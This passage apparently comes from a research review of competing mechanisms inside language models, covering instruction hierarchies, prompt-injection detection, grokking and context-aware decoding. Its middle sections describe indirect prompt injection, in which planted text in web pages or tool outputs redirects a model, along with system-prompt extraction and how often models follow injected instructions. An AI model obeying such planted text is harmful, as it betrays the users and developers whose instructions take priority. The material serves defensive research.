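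A researcher could tell a gate from a contest by keeping the name the same and changing the question. They could ask about Karpathy's field, employers and papers, and separately measure how well the model recalls each fact by having it complete plain sentences. If refusals depend only on his name, they should be about equally common for all three topics. If they are rarer for facts the model recalls better, either the answers are competing with the refusal or the gate responds to individual facts.

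An intervention could test whether answering and declining are in a contest or a gate controls which one happens. On a question the model declines but knows the answer to, researchers could strengthen the features that promote the right answer while holding the known-entity, known-answer and "can't answer" features at their original values. If there is a contest, a modest increase should make the model answer. If there is a gate, the model should keep declining until someone changes the features that operate it. The increase would have to stay within the range that occurs on ordinary questions, because a large enough push can make the model output almost any word.

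Researchers could also supply the start of the reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this by beginning the model's response with a statement that it has detected a thought, then testing whether it can name the concept. The same method would show whether a model can state Carlini's field when its reply already begins as an answer. An invented researcher would again be a useful control, since the model should have no reliable information about him. Success with Carlini would rule out a missing ability as the cause of the original refusal, but it wouldn't show whether a gate or a contest caused it.

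## Conflicting instructions from system prompts, users and inserted text

A company that builds a product on a language model usually starts each conversation with a *system prompt*, a text that sets rules such as "Answer only questions about cooking". The user's messages come next, and if the model can search the web or read email, what it retrieves enters the conversation too. Any of these texts can contain instructions, which can conflict. The user may ask the cooking assistant for tax advice, or a third party may have added a sentence to a recipe page telling the model to recommend a particular shop. Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction an *indirect prompt injection*.

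A transformer receives the system prompt, user messages and inserted text as one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. But the same layers process every token, and Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. The markers affect the output only because the model learned what they mean during training.

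A model may follow the wrong source because the signal for where each instruction came from is present but has too little weight to win the competition with other signals. Or the model may never represent the source reliably, in which case changing the weights of these signals can't enforce the right priority. A similar conflict arises when a prompt contradicts a memorized fact, but for conflicting instructions, developers have stated which source should take priority.

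### The intended order of priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed that models rank system prompts above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. Models should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with the higher ones. For example, a model set up by the system prompt as a car sales assistant should speak Spanish if the user asks. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it can't continue otherwise.

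To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, gave the parts different levels of priority, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They report a 63% improvement in GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused some harmless requests.

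Training on these examples rewards the right response but doesn't determine how the model produces it. The model could learn to track the source of each instruction, or to spot wording typical of injections. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five levels and notes that earlier published methods stop at three or four.

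Some training signals may even teach models to put the user above the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) examines judge models, which score other models' answers. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user, and most judges scored significantly worse than random guessing on one set of these conflicts. A developer who used these judges in training would reward models for breaking the hierarchy.

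### How often models follow it

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Overall compliance with the hierarchy ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models complied in 84.6% of cases when the user contradicted the system prompt, but in only 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user. (All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, a security company.)

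Several models resisted inserted instructions to take unauthorized tool actions more reliably than inserted instructions to change the language or facts of their answers. A model that ranked instructions only by their source should resist both kinds equally, so resistance probably depends partly on the content of the instruction.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 simpler conflicts that a program can check, such as a system prompt that asks for JSON (a data format) and a user who asks for plain prose. The system prompt prevailed in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model. The failures don't come from an inability to follow the instructions, because each model followed them at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them.

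To measure the influence of the system prompt as a source, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and calculated

authority effect = compliance with the system prompt − compliance with the corresponding instruction when both come from the user

The effect was +0.45 in Gemma-4-31B, +0.02 in Gemma-3-27B and −0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B. A model that didn't distinguish the two sources should have an effect near zero, so Llama-3.1-8B's output does depend on where the instruction appears, but in the wrong direction. Gemma-3-27B's effect may be near zero because its chat format has no separate system role. The format puts the system prompt into the user's message, so no marker shows which instruction has priority.

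### Suppressing a forbidden answer

When a model does follow the system prompt over a competing tendency, researchers can look for the components responsible. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Llama-2-7b-chat. The system prompt told the model to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a particular word. The user's message was an unfinished fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Forbidding "California" creates a conflict between recall and the instruction, whereas forbidding "Florida" does not.

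Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Dividing the odds by 1,000 would lower a word's probability from 96% (odds of 24 to 1) to about 2%. The effect may be this large partly because the researchers kept only facts that the model normally answered correctly and on which the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold.

Wang and colleagues divided the model's final vector into 1,057 contributions, from 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the original input token. They then patched one contribution at a time from a run that forbids the right answer into a run that forbids a wrong one. A component's importance is the average change in the log-odds of the right answer:

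importance = log-odds after the replacement − log-odds before it

where log-odds means log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) for a probability *p*. All other contributions stayed fixed, so this measures only a component's direct effect on the output. The most important head, head 9 in layer 18, scored about −0.37. It cuts the odds to 10^(−0.37), or 43% of their previous value, which is far from enough to explain a 1,000-fold drop.

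Replacing the top 35 components together, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, reproduced the full effect. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34, although they have many more components. Some lower-ranked components also suppress the word, so 35 isn't the total number that do. Others raise its score, and these opposing contributions partly cancel in the full model.

The researchers had hoped to find a clean circuit but found a collection of heads that work differently from one another. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 20% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. Head 9 in layer 18 gave it 57%. But head 27 in layer 31, the twelfth most important component, gave it only 0.04%. A head outside the top 35 attended to the word more than head 27 did and had a stronger general tendency to suppress what it attends to. Wang and colleagues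 could not fully explain how even one of the suppressing heads determines where to attend.

The heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so something besides the instruction must affect at least some of them. This resembles copy suppression in GPT-2 small, where a head lowers the score of a word that earlier components already predict. Llama-2 may carry out the instruction partly with heads that suppress repetition in general. This would fit the model's replacement answers, which were usually the next-ranked word that wasn't a close variant of the forbidden one. For example, if "Football" and "Futbol" ranked above "Tennis", the model answered "Tennis".

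Such heads can also suppress an answer that isn't forbidden. In one example, the right answer appeared in an unrelated part of the system prompt and a different word was forbidden, yet the right answer's probability fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. Restoring the top suppressing head's normal contribution raised it to 37.3%, making it the most likely answer again. Restoring the top three heads and four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%. Recall had still favoured the right answer, but suppression outweighed it in the competition between them. The researchers found similar failures in the 13-billion-parameter model but not in the largest one, which they examined less closely. They also acknowledge that the mechanism might look simpler if they divided the model into something other than heads and layers.

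### Attention that moves to inserted text

Inserted instructions can also change which instruction the model attends to. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention each head gives to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. When the data contained an injection, some heads shifted their attention from the original instruction to the inserted one, which the paper calls the *distraction effect*. The effect was larger for types of injection that succeeded more often.

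To find the heads, they used 30 ordinary sentences, with and without a simple inserted instruction. A head qualifies if

normal mean − 4 × normal standard deviation > injected mean + 4 × injected standard deviation

Suppose a head gives the original instruction an average of 60% of its attention on normal data and 20% on injected data, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. It qualifies because four standard deviations below the first average (60 − 12 = 48) is still higher than four standard deviations above the second (20 + 16 = 36). In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3% of heads, or roughly three, passed this test. The detector averages their attention to the original instruction and flags a prompt when the average is too low.

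Hung and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random injected prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. For Llama 3, using all the heads instead of the selected few lowered the detector's score on the second benchmark from 0.986 to 0.821.

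The attention shift is only a correlation, because these experiments didn't change the heads' attention to see whether the answer changed. Changing their attention is one of the proposed ways to correct a model while it runs. The shift also depends on the kind of prompt. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) retested the detector in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, research that HiddenLayer sponsored. The detector averaged 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools for tasks such as banking and the injections sit inside long tool outputs.

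In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave *more* attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo prompt contained an injection. The original method discards these heads. A classifier that weighted every head, trained on AgentDojo examples, averaged 0.94 across the five models. The attention patterns therefore contain information about the injection, but the heads don't all shift attention away from the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

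### Detecting an injection and following it

A detector can detect an injection without indicating whether the model will follow it. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, separating successful from unsuccessful injections. The table gives AUROC for two of the detectors, Attention Tracker and PIShield, against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. PIShield is a classifier trained on activations to tell clean prompts from injected ones.

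| Detector and model | Successful injections | Unsuccessful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker was better at detecting injections that the models followed, while PIShield was better at detecting those they resisted. This may be because a strong internal sign of an injection helps the model resist it. But the successful and unsuccessful injections were worded differently, and the researchers had rewritten some failed ones until they worked. An obvious injection might be easy for both PIShield and the model to detect, even if the internal sign that PIShield detects doesn't help the model resist.

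PIShield's score of 0.82 on successful injections in Gemma suggests that the model's activations often reveal an injection even when the model follows it. Gupta and Tembey describe more direct evidence from Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had detected the injection in its activations. In 47% of these turns, the model mentioned the risk but took no defensive action. Those failures can't all come from missing the injection, although a model can describe text as risky without representing that it has lower priority.

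### How models represent who is speaking

Detecting an injection also differs from representing its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for representations of a text's source in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles (system, user, tool, the model's answer and its private reasoning), then trained linear classifiers to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifiers could learn only from the effects of the markers.

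The researchers then applied these *role probes* to messages from 200 real conversations. When they marked text in a typical user's style as tool output, the probes still assigned the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. The style of the text affected the probes' output much more than the marker did. In 1,000 trials with a command inserted into a web page, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user-role probability to 70% in the group with the highest.

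The probe's estimated probability that a token belonged to the system prompt fell steadily with distance from the start of the text, and inserting system markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline is why long system prompts lose priority.

They conclude that the model's internal representation has no boundary between roles. The evidence is suggestive, but a probe finds only one direction per role, and another direction might record the marker separately. Style didn't indicate a role in the web text, so training didn't steer the probe away from directions that style also affects. A stricter test would train a probe on text in which style and markers vary independently. If that probe could identify tool output written in a user's style, the activations would contain the text's source, and the failure would be in how the model uses that information.

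In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found some evidence of that kind of failure. Signals related to a conflict appeared early in the network, and they were stronger for conflicts between system and user than for conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus, but the model consistently resolved only the social conflicts.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to change which instruction Llama-3.1-8B follows, since it was the model with the strongest reversed priority. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which instruction was in the system prompt. The activations therefore contain information about which instruction will win, but the outcome may already be fixed by that token. The result doesn't show that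 the model represents which instruction should take priority.

The researchers therefore trained probes for four of the conflicts, averaged the probes' directions at layer 12 and added the result to the model's activations. Among coherent answers, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes at that layer raised compliance only to 16%, so a direction that predicts the model's behavior well won't necessarily work for changing it.

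Each conflict had two versions, with the instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user. A vector that simply favoured bulleted over numbered lists would raise compliance in one version of the list conflict and lower it in the other. But compliance exceeded 65% in both versions of the list and greeting conflicts. The added vector was the same each time, so the model itself must have had information about which instruction was in the system prompt. This is the best evidence here for a lost competition. On the JSON and verb tense conflicts, the vector worked in only one version, perhaps because it just favoured a particular format or tense.

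Even the list result has another explanation. The system prompt always comes first, so the vector may favour the earlier instruction rather than the higher-ranking one. Adding the vector when both instructions are in the user's message would help to distinguish the two. If the model then followed whichever came first, the vector would be acting on order, and the experiment would no longer show that the model represents the system prompt's authority.

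### Marking every token with its source

If the source signal is too weak, developers could build it into the input. Normally, the word "send" starts with the same vector whether it comes from the system prompt or from a web page, and the model must work out its source from surrounding tokens. A simple alternative is

input vector = word vector + source vector

with a different source vector for each level of priority. The software that assembles the prompt would choose this vector, so an attacker could imitate a user's style without changing the label. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite a method by Wu and colleagues (2025) that encodes priority in the input, and *ASIDE* (2025) also proposes separating instructions from data through the model's architecture.

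Labelling tokens by source puts that information into the first layer, but later layers may not use it. In ordinary training data, style and source almost always agree, so a model could keep relying on style. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to separate roles learned shortcuts based on position instead. Training would therefore need many examples in which the style or position suggests one source and the label gives another. If a model trained this way still followed inserted text even though its later layers represented the source accurately, missing source information could not explain the failure.

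## How training produces rival mechanisms and sets their strength

Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, averaged over all the training text. Any mechanism that lowers this average can stay, even if it fails on some inputs, which is why copying and recall coexist. Similarly, a model that identifies the source of a message by its style predicts ordinary text about as well as one that uses the markers, so training does little to favor either method.

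Suppose that copying lowers the loss by 0.5 on 2% of tokens and raises it by 2 on another 0.1% (invented values). Its net effect on the average is

−0.5 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.001 = −0.008

so removing it would make the model worse overall. Training could instead build a second mechanism that overrides copying on the bad 0.1%, but even a perfect override would lower the average loss by only 0.002. The pressure to build it is weak, and an error on rare inputs can outlast a great deal of training.

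### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

The most precise theory of which mechanism wins comes from research on *grokking*, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later in training begins to get the new ones right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, one that stores the examples and one that computes answers by a general rule. Both can fit the training data perfectly, so something other than training accuracy must determine which one wins.

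Their answer is weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits lower the first term by making the network more confident in right answers, but they require larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 to reach a certain logit and the general one needs 12, their penalties are 200α and 72α, and training can lower the total by moving weight to the general circuit. The memorizing circuit dominates at first only because the network learns it faster.

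Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a general one handles new examples without changing. The theory therefore predicts a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient and below which training should favor the memorizing circuit.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which no rule can predict, so these networks could only memorize. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit, whereas generalizing networks did not.

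The theory also predicted a reversal, called *ungrokking*. When networks that had already generalized perfectly were trained further on a small subset of the same data, their accuracy on other examples fell sharply to near zero if the subset was below a certain size. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. The networks saw no new or contradictory examples, so training can evidently dismantle a working mechanism once it is no longer the more efficient one. If the right mechanism is losing the competition and training continues, the model could lose the ability entirely.

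When the training set is near the critical size, the two circuits might instead end up evenly matched. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six settled at middling accuracy. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully. The researchers suspect that many of the six would also have done so with longer training, so a lasting balance seems hard to produce in this task.

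This explanation of grokking may not apply to language. It requires two well-separated groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, whereas Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many kinds of circuit with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. The theory is incomplete even for small networks, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly.

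### Shifts between algorithms

Memorizing has no lasting advantage in modular addition because the general rule fits the training data equally well. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied a task in which it does have one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The model can predict the next state in two ways:

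- *Inference* counts what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, much as an induction circuit does, and works on any chain.
- *Retrieval* works out which training chain produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. It needs less of the sequence to predict well, but it fails on new chains.

Retrieval and inference each also have a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs. Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions matched the model's output almost perfectly. Trained on 64 chains, the model began with crude inference, switched to full inference, and after about 1,000 training steps drifted towards retrieval. Its predictions kept improving on the training chains but got worse on new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same drift from generalizing to memorizing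 after long training.

A single mechanism could produce blended predictions, so a weighted average that fits the output doesn't prove that four mechanisms exist. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) therefore traces the circuits. In the full versions of both inference and retrieval, the first attention layer reads the previous state. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current state when the mechanism is inference, or averages over the whole sequence to summarize which chain is running when it is retrieval. When the researchers copied this summary from one chain's sequence into another's, the model's predictions followed the first chain.

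They also explain why an early lead matters. Suppose that the model mixes the predictions of circuits *a* and *b*:

p = ϑ·pₐ + (1 − ϑ)·p_b

Training raises ϑ whenever *a* gives the actual next state a higher probability than *b* does. It also scales the updates to *a*'s weights by ϑ and those to *b*'s weights by 1 − ϑ, so at ϑ = 0.9 the factor for *a* is nine times the factor for *b*. The leading circuit keeps improving while the other barely learns, even if the other would eventually have been better.

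Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how fast each circuit was learned. Normally, their model memorized if it trained on fewer than about 94 chains and developed inference if it trained on more. Slowing only the inference circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorization, by including each chain's identity in the input, raised the threshold tenfold. Neither change affects which algorithm is best on the data, so the outcome near the threshold must depend on learning speed.

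They estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the model generalizes first and memorizes later. Above the second, it apparently never memorizes, because it can't reliably store that many chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since a model that hasn't memorized yet might still do so with more training.

### Rivals that share parts

Two mechanisms can compete for one part of a network while both depend on another part. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing two labeled examples. One example was always a different drawing of the same character, so the model could copy its label, which is *in-context learning*. Each character also kept the same label throughout training,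 so the model could memorize the pairings instead.

To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. If training paired X with 24 and Y with 25, the test prompt paired X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked about X. Copying gives 25 and memory gives 24. Early in training the model mostly copied, and by the end it always gave the memorized label. But under this final strategy, *context-constrained in-weights learning*, the model picks the memorized label only if that label appears somewhere in the prompt. When the label was missing, the model performed barely above chance.

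Singh and colleagues then combined layers from different stages of training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model hardly changed their behaviour, except in the very earliest versions. Freezing the first layer at any stage froze the balance between the strategies. The shift therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The new strategy reused the second layer's existing induction heads.

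This sharing also helped copying develop. Networks trained on data that required copying got stuck for a long time, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a model that had ended up relying on memory. That layer had taken part in copying earlier, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from networks for which copying had never been useful. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still worked, while earlier and later ones didn't.

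If rival mechanisms in language models overlap like this, ablating a shared head would weaken both, so the answer could change little even though each mechanism depends on that head. A head's role at one training checkpoint would also be a poor predictor of its role at a later one.

Singh and colleagues suspected that copying eventually lost because matching two different drawings is harder than recalling a fixed label. When they made the matching drawing identical to the one the model had to label, copying remained dominant in the small model and a 12-layer one. They changed only the data, and copying, the faster strategy, persisted because it was no longer worse in the long run.

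### Common facts and rare ones

Facts can also compete, as in *knowledge overshadowing*, where a model answers a question about something rare with the answer that fits more common, similar cases. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on groups of random tokens. Each of the simplest groups had six prompts that shared a four-token background and differed in one other token. Five of the prompts had the same answer, and the sixth had a different one.

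Early in training, the models often gave the common answer to nearly all the rare prompts, but this error later disappeared. Huang and colleagues explain this by the rare prompts' share of the total loss. At first the model gets every prompt wrong, and the common answer is correct for five sixths of them, so learning it removes most of the loss. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare prompts, so the model mainly learns the exception.

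Larger models made the error sooner and recovered from it sooner. Models trained on more data also made the error sooner, but they needed more passes through the data to recover because there were more exceptions to learn. Recovery was faster when the common answer outnumbered the rare one by 100 to 1 than when it did so by 5 to 1. This doesn't show that a rarer fact is easier to learn, because the total amount of data was fixed, so the 100-to-1 dataset had only about a seventeenth as many exceptions.

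Overshadowing at its peak may not be a lost competition. Heads that attended strongly to the one distinguishing token appeared as the models recovered and tended to disappear as the error grew. If no head reads that token, the model lacks the ability to tell the prompts apart, so the failure isn't a competition between mechanisms. The best evidence for competition comes from a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model partway through recovery. On some prompts, removing connections made it give the rare answer instead of the common one. But the search chose those connections for their effect on these two answers, which makes success easier to obtain.

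### Two stored answers to one question

Sometimes the training data itself disagrees. Pham and colleagues, whose models learned two contradictory biographies of the same invented people, found that the conflict became visible only in the last few layers. Their patches of whole attention layers often failed to change the answer, so they also worked with individual heads. For each person, they took the cases in which the model gave the second biography's answer and found the 30 heads that contributed most to it. They then set those heads to zero, or only the ones that did not also strongly support the first biography's answer. The table shows how often the model switched to the first answer:

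| Model | All 30 heads, invented people | Specialized heads, invented people | Specialized heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 66.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 84.0% | 40.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 99.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 81.7% | 20.3% |

Zeroing a head can't supply the name of a university, so the first answer must already have had support elsewhere in the model, which is strong evidence of competition. For the invented people, zeroing all 30 heads worked less well than zeroing only the specialized ones, by a wide margin in every model except GPT-2 XL, probably because some of the 30 supported both answers. Multiplying the heads behind the first answer by 5 changed even more answers (84% to 99% for invented people, 48% to 78% for real facts), but the effect of such a strong intervention is weaker evidence of how close the competition was.

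Pham and colleagues also looked for a set of heads that handles conflicts in general. Patching the heads that ranked highly in at least half the cases changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the two answers, with the more strongly activated circuit determining the output, although they describe their search as coarse.

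More training on the same biographies shouldn't settle such a conflict. If half the passages name one university and half name another, and nothing in the wording indicates which will follow, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 50%. Training would favour one mechanism over the other only if the data were different or included a cue, such as a date.

### When more data, size or training should help

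Together, these experiments suggest that the same change in training can strengthen the right mechanism in one task and weaken it in another:

| Change | Should favour the right answer if | Should not if |
|---|---|---|
| More varied data | It follows from a general rule | The new data contains the same contradictions |
| Larger model | It is a rare fact that needs storing | It needs a general rule, and memorizing suffices on the training data |
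| Longer training | Most of the remaining loss comes from the failing inputs | The wrong mechanism predicts the training data better, or the failing inputs almost never occur |

The second row rests on two results, which suggest that extra capacity to memorize helps a model learn exceptions but hinders it from discovering rules. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learned exceptions faster. When Park and colleagues made their model four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before it developed full inference, presumably because the wider model could memorize more easily.

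Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, complicates the third row. Varma and colleagues cite concurrent work in which in-context learning faded during long training without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Weight decay may therefore preserve a general mechanism that optimizing for training accuracy alone would not.

None of these experiments trained a model of more than 4 billion parameters, and most trained one- or two-layer models on artificial data. The nearest evidence from larger models is observational. Yu and colleagues found that a country's frequency affected recall of its capital in Pythia, but the effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. This fits the prediction that rare facts catch up with common ones given enough capacity and training, but only if those facts were rare in Qwen3's training data.

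Recall still competed with the prompt in the same models, whose answers depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The theory gives no reason to expect this competition to disappear, because training on ordinary text rewards both recalling facts and using information in the prompt, and a larger model can become better at both.

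## Changing the balance at inference time

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change which mechanism wins while the model runs. Some methods adjust the final scores before the model picks a token. Others change attention heads, as in the capitals and iPhone experiments and in RASteer. All of these methods work with what the model already computes, and in most of them the user chooses which answer to favour.

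### Subtracting the scores without the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding* (CAD) for models that pay too little attention to a document in the prompt. At each step, the model scores the next token twice, once with the document and once with only the question and the answer so far. CAD then combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

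Setting *a* to 0 gives ordinary decoding. The table uses invented scores and *a* = 1:

| | With context | Without context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context's answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Memorized answer | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

With ordinary decoding, the memorized answer wins by 0.5 points. Without the document it would lead by 2.5, so the document has shifted the balance by 2.0 points towards its own answer. CAD adds *a* times this shift, so the document's answer leads by −0.5 + 2.0*a* and wins once *a* exceeds 0.25. If the document didn't change the model's scores, CAD would have no effect.

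A third answer can also get the highest adjusted score. Suppose another name scores 1.5 with the document and −1.5 without it. It ranks last of the three with the document, but its adjusted score is 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, the highest. CAD raises the scores of words that the document makes more likely, which may include words the document doesn't support.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents where a random name replaces the right answer. The model should answer with the replacement. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap, where the model must give a proverb an unfamiliar ending, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Among OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gains on both tasks grew with size. Shi and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying more on memory.

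But overriding memory may not explain the whole gain. CAD also raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original questions, whose documents contain the true answer. The scoring required an exact match, so CAD could have helped by making the model's answers shorter or more regular.

### Subtracting a weaker model or an earlier layer

CAD is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which originally subtracted a small model's scores from a large model's. The difference mostly reflects what the large model has learned and the small one hasn't. If the large model gives a repeated phrase 5.0 and a fact 4.5, while the small model gives them 4.5 and 2.0, the differences are 0.5 and 2.5. The fact now scores higher because the small model also tends to repeat phrases but lacks the large model's knowledge.

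DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) needs only one model. It takes the last layer's scores and subtracts those read from an earlier layer, on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) notes that DoLa also applies when the answer isn't limited to information in a document.

The assumption can fail when the examples in a prompt have false labels. In that case, GPT-J's middle layers are more accurate than its last layer, so subtracting a middle layer would push the model further towards the false label. Readings from early layers can also be biased towards particular words, and subtracting these readings would bias the output against those words.

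### Setting the strength for each input

A fixed *a* applies the same correction whether the document is decisive or nearly irrelevant. AdaCAD increases the correction as the predictions with and without the document diverge, and CoCoA also considers how confident each prediction is. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, compared these methods with plain prompting and with their own method, NWCAD, which usually picks one of the two predictions instead of blending them. For each token, it applies these rules in order:

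1. If the two predictions are similar and the one without the document is confident, use the one without it.
2. Otherwise, if the prediction with the document is at least slightly confident, use that.
3. Otherwise, fall back on a blend such as CoCoA's.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model judged whether each answer was right. The misleading documents mention a plausible but wrong detail, such as a nearby year. The helpful ones contain the answer to a question that Llama got wrong without them.

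| Method | Misleading document | Helpful document | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the document | 51.3% | 85.5% | 62.2% |
| CAD | 32.5% | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 48.5% | 86.1% | 66.1% |
| CoCoA | 39.7% | 83.1% | 66.4% |
| NWCAD | 52.2% | 86.2% | 67.0% |

Plain prompting beat CAD on nine of ten test sets, and it also did so with Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B. The exception was always NQ-Swap, where the document contradicts the true answer by design. CAD therefore seems to help with strong conflicts but hurt elsewhere. NWCAD beat plain prompting on nine of the ten sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but by more than a point on only two.

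When answers were scored by exact match, however, CAD beat plain prompting on six of the ten sets for Llama-3.1-8B and tied on one. A method can raise its exact-match score by making the model answer with just a name, so the earlier gains on NQ-Swap are also harder to interpret.

The results for misleading documents are the least certain. Adding such a document lowered plain prompting's accuracy from 60.4% to 36.2% by exact match, but raised it from 40.8% to 51.3% by the judge's scoring. NWCAD scored 66% by exact match in the main results but 31% on a subset of 100 questions, a gap far too large to be due to chance. CoCoA scored 64.6% when it could end its answer freely and 17.6% when a default setting forced it to continue. However, CAD did much worse than plain prompting on these documents by both measures (11.4% against 36.2% by exact match).

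NWCAD used the blend for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and replacing it with the prediction made with the document gave almost the same results. Tao and Agrawal conclude that choosing the right source at each step matters more than mixing the two.

### Steering attention and removing heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which lets the user mark part of the prompt. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the attention to all other text by a small number, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If a head gives 10% of its attention to a marked instruction and 90% to the rest, multiplying the rest by 0.1 reduces it to 9%. After rescaling, the instruction receives 10/19 of the attention, or about 53%.

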